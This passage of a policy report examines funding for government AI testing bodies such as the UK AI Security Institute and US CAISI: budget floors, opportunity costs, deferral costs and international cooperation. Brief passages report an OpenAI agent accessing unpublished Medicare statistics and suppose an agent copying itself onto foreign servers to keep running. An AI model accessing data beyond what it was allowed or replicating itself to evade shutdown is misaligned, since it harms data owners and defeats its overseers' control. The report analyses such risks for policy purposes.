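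A government could argue that AISI had grown very quickly and that a few years of steady funding might help it consolidate. But £60 million in 2029/30 may not be enough for the operations of 2025/26, because prices and the cost of a reliable test are both likely to have changed.

### What happens to a flat £60 million

With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26. That is 16% less than AISI's £66 million. To keep the £66 million constant in real terms, the government would have to spend about £277 million over the four years instead of £240 million.

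The loss can be much larger for testing than for the budget as a whole. Suppose that in 2026/27 a body spends £10 million on the computing for its tests and £50 million on staff and everything else. (AISI's real division of costs may be quite different.) Everything except computing then rises by 2% a year, and managers avoid layoffs, so the tests get whatever is left. After t years, the share of the planned tests that the body can afford is

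share = (60 − 50 × 1.02^t) / (10 × (1 + r)^t)

where r is the yearly rise in the cost of running the same programme of tests. The table compares two values of r. The lower one is ordinary inflation of 2%. The higher one is 50%, which would result if the tokens needed rose 4.5-fold each year while the price of a token fell by two-thirds.

| | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
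| Budget | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Staff and other costs | £50m | £51m | £52m | £53.1m |
| Left for tests | £10m | £9m | £8m | £6.9m |
| Share of tests affordable, costs up 2% a year | 100% | 88% | 77% | 65% |
| Share of tests affordable, costs up 50% a year | 100% | 60% | 35% | 21% |

By the final year, even ordinary inflation cuts testing by a third, although the total budget has lost less than 6% of its value since 2026/27. If test costs rise by 50% a year, testing falls by four-fifths while the body still employs all its original staff.

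Managers would probably react before then by leaving vacancies open or using AI agents to save staff time, and they might also make each test less thorough. If token prices fell faster than the number of tokens needed rose, the flat budget would buy more testing each year. The example is quite sensitive to r, which nobody can forecast four years ahead with much confidence.

### Four ways to write the commitment

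Here is what four different promises would cost in the same example, with test costs rising by 50% a year:

| Commitment | Budget in 2029/30 | Total over four years | Share of planned tests affordable in 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash floor of £60 million | £60m | £240m | 21% |
| The same floor in real terms | £63.7m | £247m | 31% |
| Output floor: every major model tested | £86.8m | £287m | 100% |
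| Target of £100 million by 2029/30, in equal steps | £100m | £320m | 139% |

The amounts for the two spending floors assume that the government pays no more than it has to.

A cash floor is the easiest kind to write and check, since anyone can compare two numbers in a budget. Inflation reduces its value a little every year without any minister deciding on a cut. A finance ministry may like this because it puts steady pressure on the funded body to become more efficient.

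Indexing the floor to prices protects it against ordinary inflation and adds only £7 million over the four years. But a general price index tracks things like wages, rents and food, not the cost of the tokens needed to test an agent on a week of work. Competition for AI researchers can also push their pay up faster than prices. In the example, the indexed floor still pays for less than a third of the tests.

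An output floor comes closest to what the public wants from a testing body, but it is also the hardest to define. A rule that AISI must test every major model has to define "major". If 40 models qualified in 2029/30 instead of 20, the budget in the example would rise to about £121 million. The rule also has to define "test", or a body short of money could comply with a few cheap runs. To prevent that, the floor has to specify something like the minimum informative budgets that AISI is working on.

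AISI relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, so a company could also make the British government miss its own floor by withholding a model. A workable floor might be a promise to test every major model within a fixed time after AISI gets access.

Unlike all of these, a dated target commits the government to growth. In the table it pays for more than the planned tests, which leaves room for new ones. However, a government could hold the budget at £60 million for three years, jump to £100 million in the fourth and still meet the target. It would save £40 million, but the testing body would have to absorb two-thirds more money in one year, and its hiring record suggests it would struggle. Yearly milestones prevent the government from leaving the whole increase to the final year.

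### When each one helps

Targets are most useful to a body that everyone agrees is too small. Managers can use them to plan staff numbers, and job candidates have some reason to think that a post will last. Outsiders can also use them to calculate a shortfall, as they can for the AI Office with Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff. DSIT's footnote doesn't give enough information to do this for AISI.

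The main weakness of spending targets is that the deadline often falls after an election, so ministers get credit for announcing a target that their successors have to fund. A target can also lead a government to count the wrong thing. For example, a body that must have 160 people by December 2030 may fill its last posts with whoever is available.

The argument for spending floors is that they remove the temptation to make short-term cuts, from which teams recover slowly. A finance ministry can cut £15 million from a testing body in one budget and restore it in the next, but the money won't bring back the people who left for AI companies in between, or their knowledge of tests that had taken months to build. If rebuilding takes as long as the AI Office's 18-month wait for a head of its safety unit, the body can lose two or three years of reliable testing to a one-year cut.

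This argument supports protecting a core of specialists and their equipment more than a whole budget. A testing body can restart its computing within a day and its outside grants within months, so there is less reason to protect those from a temporary cut. The argument also assumes that the team is worth keeping. If AI agents took over most of the work, or a government decided to rely on another country's tests, a floor would preserve staff the government no longer needed.

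A government can combine a spending floor that funds its present team with a target that would fund a larger one. AI testing is too recent for anyone to know how well governments keep such promises, but they have made similar ones for foreign aid, defence and drug regulation.

### What became of Britain's aid target

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid by the mid-1970s. Britain accepted the target in 1974 but set no date, and its aid stayed well below that level for the next thirty years. In 2004 the government set a deadline of 2013, and it met the target that year. This is some evidence that setting a deadline matters, although the leaders of all three main parties also supported the target by then.

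In 2015, Parliament turned the target into something like a floor by passing an act that required ministers to meet 0.7% every year. The only consequence for missing it was that the responsible minister would have to explain why to Parliament, and the act listed economic and fiscal circumstances among the acceptable reasons. The act also ruled out enforcement through the courts.

The government soon treated the floor as a ceiling too. Aid came to almost exactly 0.7% of national income in every year from 2013 to 2020. When the pandemic shrank the economy in 2020, the government cut up to £2.9 billion from that year's planned aid to keep the total from exceeding 0.7%.

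Later that year, ministers announced that they would spend 0.5% from 2021, without repealing the act. Aid fell from £14.5 billion to £11.4 billion in a year. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, had £120 million less than it had already committed to aid-funded projects, and had to reduce or end grants that were under way. In 2025 the next government announced that it would cut aid further, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence.

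Even the 0.5% did not guarantee the same amount of help abroad. International rules let donors count as aid some of the cost of supporting refugees in the donor country during their first year. In 2022 Britain spent about £3.7 billion, or 29% of its aid, this way. The spending met a real need, but it used money meant for poor countries to pay for accommodation in Britain.

An AI testing budget could also stay the same on paper while paying for less testing, so a spending floor needs to list what counts toward it. Officials could keep AISI's budget at £60 million but give it new duties, such as training other departments to use AI, or charge it for secure computers it shares with those departments. The same could happen to NIST's $55 million, because "AI research and measurement science" covers much besides safety.

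Tying spending to national income would work badly for AI safety, because the number of frontier models that need testing does not fall in a recession. It made some sense for aid, where the aim was to share a burden fairly between countries.

### NATO's slow success

NATO's experience is more encouraging for supporters of targets. In 2014 its members agreed on a guideline, which was not legally binding, of spending 2% of GDP on defence. Countries below 2% would aim to move towards it within a decade, and those already there would aim to stay, so it was a target for most members and a loose floor for the rest.

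Only three NATO members met the guideline in 2014, and only seven of 30 met it in 2022. More than half had met it by the 2024 deadline, and NATO estimated that all members with armed forces would meet it in 2025. Spending by European members and Canada rose from about 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to about 2% in 2024.

It is hard to credit NATO's spending target with much of the improvement. Most of it came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and successive American presidents had pressed the allies to spend more. The target probably helped by making that pressure specific. NATO publishes every member's figure, so a government that fell short had to defend its shortfall publicly every year.

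NATO's target of 2% of GDP measures defence spending, so some countries could meet it without becoming much stronger militarily. Greece has consistently spent more than 2%, but a large part of its defence budget goes on pay and pensions. In 2015 Britain began counting items such as war pensions towards its total, as NATO's rules allowed. NATO tried to limit the problem with a second guideline, that a fifth of defence spending should go on major equipment and related research. A testing body could have a similar rule for the share of its budget spent on running evaluations.

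In 2025 NATO allies set a target of spending 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% can go on related spending such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. Members have to submit annual plans showing a credible path to the target, which should make delay more visible than it was after 2014, and they will review progress in 2029. However, governments may relabel other spending to fit the wider category, and Italian politicians soon suggested that a bridge to Sicily might count.

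This history is discouraging for AI safety because defence budgets rose most after a war had made the need clear. A government that waited for a comparable event in AI would have to build its testing capacity during the emergency.

### A floor with a penalty

American drug regulation has a spending floor, with a financial penalty for going below it. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies fees for reviewing new medicines. Drug companies were willing to pay for faster decisions, but they didn't want Congress to cut its own contribution and let the fees make up the difference, so the law attaches conditions to the fees.

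Under the version in force since 1997, the FDA must refund the fees unless Congress appropriates at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA can use the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviewing drugs, again based on 1997 and adjusted for inflation. Failing to meet either condition would put well over $1 billion a year at risk.

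The floor on public spending has held for decades. The median time to approve a standard new drug also fell, from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by congressional auditors. The fees paid for the extra reviewers, and the agency had agreed to deadlines in return. The arrangement thus combined a spending floor with output targets, and the companies paying the fees had a strong incentive to check both.

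The same report found that Congress did not give the FDA enough money to cover annual pay rises. Because the agency could not let its spending on drug review fall below the minimum, it reduced staff in its other activities, which had no floor.

This problem gets worse as the number of floors grows. NIST's 2026 science account sets aside the $55 million for AI, at least $52 million for climate and energy measurement, and $405 million that NIST must pass to specified outside projects. Together these commit 41% of the account before its managers make any decisions, and the explanatory statement sets other minimums without dollar figures. Each requirement may be reasonable, but with these amounts protected, a 10% cut to the whole account would mean a cut of about 17% to everything else.

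The spending floor in the drug-fee law has also partly become a ceiling, because the law kept Congress from withdrawing its funding but gave it little reason to contribute more. Fees have grown far faster than the public minimum and now pay for most of the review programme.

A government could copy the arrangement by charging AI developers for tests and refunding them if public funding for the testers fell below a set level. Companies would then lose something when ministers cut the budget, or at least get their money back. But a developer can release a model without speaking to AISI or CAISI, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine in the United States. A fee might therefore persuade companies to avoid voluntary testing. Fees would be easier to collect in the EU, but an AI Office that depended on them would also have to show that the companies paying had no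 influence over its findings.

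## What other programmes lose when safety work is funded

Unless a government raises its total spending, extra money for AI safety leaves less for something else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of that money. Programmes shrink for many reasons, but critics of a safety budget often point to one that has shrunk and assume that safety work took its money.

Safety work displaces another programme if that programme would otherwise have received the money. A government defers a programme by carrying it out later than planned, and cancels it by giving it up for good. It may do either to a programme that safety work has displaced, but it may also defer a programme for unrelated reasons, such as to borrow less.

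### A growing centre in a shrinking agency

The White House's budget request for 2027 would expand CAISI while shrinking most of the rest of NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million for the same plan, apparently because it includes about $1 million for inflation that the submission counts separately.

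Meanwhile, funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole falls from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. (Both figures leave out the projects that lawmakers assign to outside institutions.) CAISI is part of the laboratory total, so its growth hides some of the cut to everything else:

cut to other laboratory work = 843.9 − 729.2 + 17.0 = $131.7 million

CAISI's increase of $17 million is about 13% of what the other programmes lose, or 11% if the losses are measured from a baseline that NIST has already raised for inflation. The administration would also stop funding the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which receives $175 million a year. Including that loss brings the share below 6%.

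The laboratory cuts fall on nine programmes:

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement) | $253.1m | $204.5m | 19% |
| Quantum science and technology | $90.0m | $62.0m | 31% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | $57.4m | $38.0m | 34% |
| Resilience and fire research | $51.2m | $42.2m | 18% |
| Centre for neutron research | $53.3m | $45.3m | 15% |
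| Advanced manufacturing research | $43.4m | $35.9m | 17% |
| Exploratory measurement research | $25.4m | $20.0m | 21% |
| Next-generation communications | $47.2m | $43.1m | 9% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | $88.0m | $85.0m | 3% |

CAISI's growth could explain at most 13 per cent of the other laboratories' losses, and that assumes every dollar of the increase would otherwise have gone to them. If the administration gave them the whole $17 million increase instead, they would still lose about $115 million.

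It is also doubtful that NIST's laboratories would have received the $17 million if CAISI had not. A year earlier, before proposing this increase, the administration requested only about $833 million for all of NIST, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The 2027 request is for $854 million. These totals are equally consistent with the White House wanting a much smaller agency anyway and adding CAISI's money on top. House appropriators proposed a smaller rise for CAISI than the White House did, but also slightly less money for the laboratories.

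NIST justifies its cuts to both quantum research and biotechnology by saying that agencies should meet their legal duties as cheaply as possible and concentrate on core measurement science. This explanation doesn't mention CAISI. To show that funding CAISI displaced this work, a critic would need better evidence, such as a fixed total that NIST had to divide, or a document in which officials moved a named sum from one of these programmes to CAISI.

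### What the laboratories would give up

NIST would keep every post in the nine programmes and save on contracts, grants, equipment and supplies. In quantum research, cuts to grants account for $12.3 million of the savings and cuts to research contracts another $4.6 million, so much of the loss would fall on outside partners. Because the staff would stay, NIST could probably resume much of the work later, whereas it would cancel the manufacturing partnership altogether, along with its 89 posts.

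NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes would each lose about a third of their money, although Gates and Szakal list both areas among the investments that NIST would "protect". The quantum researchers develop measurement methods for quantum computers, sensors and networks, and help train specialists. The biotechnology programme produces reference materials, which are samples with precisely known properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. Some cuts may also work against CAISI's own aims, since NIST would spend less on cybersecurity while CAISI spent more on measuring how well AI can hack.

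Defenders of public science have made a broader version of this argument about the National Science Foundation. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, describes a new Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific problems. The programme isn't safety work, but it raises the same question because the White House also asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the programme but worried about the cut. The foundation had supported research behind today's AI for decades, and he expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

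Ramzanali said of the two programmes, "It's not a competition." Their purposes don't compete, but their budgets do to some extent if the total is fixed. There is little evidence of actual harm so far. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that many professors had not recruited anyone new in the past year, but the department began limiting recruitment in 2024, before these proposals.

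### Moving money inside a fixed EU budget

The AI Office is a clearer case of displacement, because the Commission put the transfer in writing. Article 8 of the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) required permanent officials to come from within the Commission's digital department and the remaining resources to come from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund of roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The programme's administrative budget paid for outside recruits such as contract staff, and the money it had set aside for AI covered the office's operating costs.

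Member states questioned the plan within days. Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported for Euronews on the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats. Several countries, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the office would have enough staff. These concerns conflicted, since a larger office would have taken more from the fund.

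The Commission replied that it was not counting on additional money in the seven-year EU budget. It expected to need about 100 people, 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 from elsewhere. The AI Office's department was also building a team of more than 100 to enforce new rules for online platforms, so the office probably competed with that team for experienced officials as well as money.

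Transformer puts the office's initial funding at €46.5 million, or about 0.6% of the Digital Europe Programme. Article 8 names budget lines but no projects, so it is hard to find out what that money would otherwise have funded. The operating money came from the AI line, so other AI projects probably lost funding. The Commission could have answered the three governments' question with a short list of the grants it had reduced or postponed.

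### What a delay costs

A programme that loses money in one budget may get it back in a later one. The cost of the delay is then

deferral cost = benefits lost during the delay + restart cost + price change − savings from the delay

Restart costs include hiring a new team or repeating a tender. The price change is negative if the programme has become cheaper during the delay. The savings are mostly interest, plus any running costs the government avoids while it waits.

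The delay to Britain's national supercomputer had nothing to do with AI safety, but it allows a rough estimate of what a programme can lose when its funding is deferred. In autumn 2023 the Conservative government promised £800 million for a very powerful computer at the University of Edinburgh and another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power for AI. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that the new Labour government shelved both in August 2024, citing billions of pounds of unfunded commitments. A separate £300 million for the AI Research Resource went ahead as planned, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

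Ten months later the government revived the supercomputer with £750 million and promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT, *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, 2025).

Whether this counts as a deferral is disputed. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it, as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. On that view, nothing was deferred. The Conservatives countered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both sides could be right, since one year's leftover money doesn't pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. But the university had treated the promise as a plan and had already spent £31 million on housing for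 the computer.

The new machine should enter service in the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre. LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* gives a date of around spring that year. The current national machine, ARCHER2, was due to close in November 2026. The National Audit Office's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags* puts the gap between the two machines at 13 months. If ministers had not shelved the project and everything else had happened ten months sooner, the gap would have been about three months.

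Judging by an estimate for ARCHER2, those ten months are worth roughly £700 million. The consultancy London Economics put the machine's benefits at more than £4.2 billion, or £8 for every £1 invested, as ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University* reports. The study covers an intended lifetime of five years, according to UKRI's *ARCHER2 High Performance Computer Evaluation* (2025), so the benefits average about £840 million a year.

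This figure is too high if the delay only postpones the benefits, because a machine that starts ten months late may also stop running ten months later than planned. At 3.5% a year, the discount rate the Treasury has long used for public projects, postponing £4.2 billion of benefits by ten months costs about £119 million. At the same rate, paying £750 million ten months later saves £21 million.

| | If the benefits come later | If ten months of benefits never come |
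|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | £119m | £700m |
| Restart cost | £0–31m | £0–31m |
| Price change | Taken as zero | Taken as zero |
| Savings | −£21m | −£21m |
| Deferral cost | £98–129m | £679–710m |

The restart line covers only the housing, and it is zero if the university can use what it built. That seems likely, because the new machine is going into an extension of the university's existing data centre.

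The price change is unknown because the two published sums may not cover the same things. The £750 million includes five years of operation and a contingency, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), but it is unclear what the £800 million would have bought. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* quotes the auditors as noting that supercomputers had become significantly more expensive in recent years. Each 1% rise in price would add £7.5 million to the cost of the delay.

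The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because they leave out the running costs saved and assume that researchers have no other computers to use. UK Research and Innovation, which owns the machine, told the auditors that it could limit the consequences of the gap. The agency also chose ARCHER2's closing date, a decision that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls inexplicable. Keeping ARCHER2 running longer might have avoided much of the loss. Parsons does see one advantage in the delay, because it gave developers time to adapt many common programs to the kind of processor the new machine will use.

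Even the lowest total is several times what the government saved, which follows almost automatically from a return of £8 for every £1. If a programme's benefits only equalled its costs, delaying it would cost little beyond restart costs and higher prices. An official deciding which programmes can safely wait should therefore look first at their returns. ARCHER2's figure, however, comes from an evaluation published by its own funder.

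Cancelling a programme may be better than delaying it, but the savings shrink as the work goes on. Computer Weekly describes a research aircraft that was retired after £46 million of its £49 million upgrade budget had been spent, which left at most £3 million of upgrade money to save.

Money that one programme gives up doesn't always reach another. For 20 months until July 2025, projects in the main British fund for research infrastructure could not bring spending forward, even when others were running late, so £18 million went unspent. Supporters of safety work who hope to use money freed by a delay elsewhere would need to check that the rules allow the transfer.

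### When the government defers its own testers

Delay harms a testing body differently, because its results go out of date. A supercomputer that opens late can still run most of the research planned for it, but an assessment of a frontier model is most useful around the time of the model's release, and a year later the developer may have replaced the model. Testing is closer to the right-hand column of the table above.

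According to the Institute for Progress, the US federal government was largely unprepared in spring 2026 for Claude Mythos's ability to carry out large cyberattacks by itself, despite more than a year of warnings. In the days after the model's release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model.

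A bigger CAISI might well have helped. President Biden had requested $50 million for the centre for 2025, and it had about $15 million when Mythos appeared. But the institute was arguing for a larger budget, and did not estimate how much damage the lack of preparation caused. Some of the problems also had little to do with CAISI's funding. More testers at NIST would not by themselves have given CISA access to the model. AISI tested Mythos before release only because Anthropic agreed.

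Congress would also probably have had to fund a larger team in the 2025 budget for it to be ready by spring 2026. It settled CAISI's 2026 budget in late January, only a few months before the release. In its plan for 2027, NIST assumes that the centre's 34 new posts will be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year, and new staff then need time to build tests.

The effect of another year's delay can be estimated from the same plan. With the increase, NIST expects CAISI to publish 8 reports on frontier models in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031. Without it, CAISI would publish 4 or 5 a year. If the increase came a year late and the centre then grew at the same pace, it would publish 46 reports by the end of 2031 instead of 54. The government would save about $16 million, or about $2 million for each of the eight reports not published.

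Whether a report is worth $2 million depends mostly on whether anyone acts on it. The count also depends on the administration letting CAISI publish its assessments again. Delay harms hiring and secure facilities more than it harms computing, which may be cheaper a year later.

### Which use of a company's computing should give way

If a regulator makes an AI company use more of its computing power for safety research, the company must use less for something else. Gan uses a model to examine whether the company should cut the computing that serves customers or the computing that makes its AI more capable.

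The model covers an imagined 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. If safety work takes computing power from customers, they get less service during that time, but every new AI model arrives on schedule. If it takes computing power from capability research, customers keep their service, but each percentage point taken delays the end of development by about three days.

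The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A unit of safety research paid for in this way reduces the accumulated danger by 25% more than one that customers pay for. But customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when development ends.

So the answer depends on how much of that freed computing power customers can use. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing behind it. After paying for the extra safety research, customers have 35.2% of the company's computing. If their share rises to c when development ends, the value of their service jumps by

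jump = √(c / 0.352) − 1

Capability research is the cheaper source if the jump is below about 34%, which means that c is below 63.5%. The two extreme cases fall on opposite sides of this threshold:

| How much of the freed computing customers can use | Their share afterwards | Jump in value | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 95% | 64% | Customers |
| None of it | 45% | 13% | Capability research |

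When customers can use all of it, they gain so much once development ends that they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting.

The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. If the regulator lets customers lose three times as much service, the threshold rises above 100%, and taking computing from capability research does less damage than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. The same happens if the company starts with more than 64% of its computing in capability research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes that the computing should come from research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

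The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% only if most of the extra safety research is done early. Giving safety research a constant share of computing, for the same loss of service, would lower it only to 58%. Knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, which is another reason why deferring safety work can be harmful.

Only part of this, the method, carries over to public budgets. For each possible source of money, a government can compare the risk reduced with the benefits lost or delayed. Ending advice to manufacturers would hurt them immediately, whereas cutting quantum research may do little harm this year but delay later work that builds on it.

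The threshold in Gan's model doesn't apply directly to government budgets. In the model, slowing capability research makes the world safer by gaining time, but slowing NIST's fire research doesn't make AI less dangerous. A company can also switch processors between uses quickly, while NIST can't use a fire laboratory for hacking tests. And the company's computing power is fixed in the model, whereas a government can borrow or raise taxes to fund both programmes.

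Gan's result for larger sums is more widely useful. The more computing the regulator takes from customers, the more they lose from each further unit, so a large increase should draw on more than one source. The Institute for Progress suggests paying for part of CAISI's growth from NIST's existing science account, and considers about 70% of that account flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $28 million to $84 million entirely from this account would take $56 million, or 8% of what the 2027 request leaves for other laboratory work. If NIST took the full $56 million from quantum research, that programme would have $6 million left.

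## Sharing capacity among several governments

A government can divert less money from its other programmes if it relies partly on work that another country has already paid for. Australia's AI Safety Institute will have about A$8 million (£4 million) a year, roughly a fifteenth of the budget of the UK's AISI, so it could not repeat AISI's work. What it has to do itself depends on how different countries' efforts combine, which varies by task.

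### Three ways that efforts combine

Test methods and research findings are public goods, meaning that one country can use them without leaving less for the others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, the amount X that all of them can use may be

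- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best shot: X = the largest single contribution
- weakest link: X = the smallest single contribution

Suppose three countries contribute £60 million, £10 million and £2 million. The table shows how much they get under each rule, and what another £2 million would add.

| Rule | Amount available | If the smallest country adds £2m | If the largest country adds £2m |
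|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | £72m | £74m | £74m |
| Best shot | £60m | £60m | £62m |
| Weakest link | £2m | £4m | £2m |

The same £2 million from the small country raises output by 3% under total effort, leaves it unchanged under best shot, and doubles it under weakest link.

The rule also affects how tempting it is to free-ride on other countries' spending. Under best shot, every country except the leader can stop paying and lose nothing. Under weakest link, a country that cuts its contribution below everyone else's reduces its own benefit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn. As predicted, they free-rode least under weakest link and most under best shot.

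### What a country has to do for itself

Test methods are close to a best-shot good. Once one team has built a good hacking test, nine weaker versions add little, and a small country can use the good one at almost no cost if the owner shares it. The small country then needs only a few people of its own who can run the test properly and tell when a result is wrong. Local tests are the exception. For example, testing whether a model follows its safety rules in Telugu requires Telugu speakers, and the country with the largest budget may not have thought to build such a test.

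The benefit of safety research depends mostly on countries' total effort, because different groups can work on different problems. There is no minimum useful contribution, so any minimum for a country has to come from an agreement about fair shares. Without such an agreement, countries will tend to give too little. If £1 million of research is worth £300,000 to each of ten countries, it is worth £3 million to them together, but any country that paid for it alone would lose £700,000. Where a problem needs a breakthrough, research looks more like a best-shot good, meaning that the result depends on the most successful single effort, and ten small national programmes may achieve less than one large one.

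Results on a particular model are also best-shot, although a second test is a useful check. If two teams each miss a fault one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in a hundred. A third and fourth team add much less. Across many models the rule is closer to total effort, since ten countries that test two models each can cover twenty. A government that can see the results still needs to be able to judge them and to run its own tests on the systems its hospitals or tax offices use.

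The weakest link matters in national incident response. If an AI agent has copied itself onto servers in three countries, which can find and shut down the copies in two hours, six hours and three days, the agent keeps running for three days. Making the fastest country faster doesn't shorten that time.

In 2026, Australia learned how little of this capacity it could get from abroad. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into unpublished statistics belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The company noticed only in August and informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Better testing in Britain or the United States might have prevented the breach, but no foreign testing body was responsible for detecting it in Australia, and neither those bodies nor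 Australia's own institute had the power to make OpenAI report it.

In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its investigation. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that companies will have to disclose such incidents and that a new regulator will be able to impose heavy fines and evaluate models independently. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, and that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

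*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, found that most of the 24 countries it covered were relatively well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review relied on public documents, so it may have missed secret arrangements. Still, if the least prepared country sets the level of protection for all, funding the least prepared countries may do more good than a larger AISI.

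### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States led the launch of the network in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

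The network has run three joint tests:

| Date | What members tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Published July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

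Members have learned more from the exercises about testing than about any particular model. In the first, experts from the three countries met weekly and recorded every choice, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the teams could then discuss how differences in their choices affected their results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, AISI's Inspect and Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together. The choice of tasks mattered less because developers had been using these benchmarks for years.

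The language exercise made better use of having many members. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists contributions from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as well as the three leaders. Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency, CSIRO, and Canada supplied work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that members divided the agent exercise by risk, and that the AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests. The agent exercise gave AISI some of its evidence on how sensitive results are to method. That sensitivity is a good reason to agree on methods before comparing results between countries.

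In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guide to best practice, which is for third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the user of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs. Members also took one open question each. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems instead of the models inside them, and Canada about what evaluators should publish. France asked what to do first when time, computing and access are short. It recommended starting from the decision that the test will inform, running a test that needs few resources, and going deeper only if that test finds a signal.

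The network appears to have no money of its own. Japan's institute lists the network's activities as workshops, bilateral meetings and directors' meetings, and does not mention a common budget. Members pay for their own staff and computing, so a joint test happens when a member volunteers to lead it. The United Kingdom and Singapore helped lead all three joint tests. This arrangement has worked for methods, where one or two active members are enough. It would work less well for incident response, because the members that most need to improve are the least able to pay.

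### How the Alignment Project reached £27 million

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million) to pay outside researchers to study alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed two British research funders, Canada's institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities and investors among the backers, and invited others to join. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had paid for about $12 million of such work the year before. The new fund was therefore a large addition to the money available in a small field.

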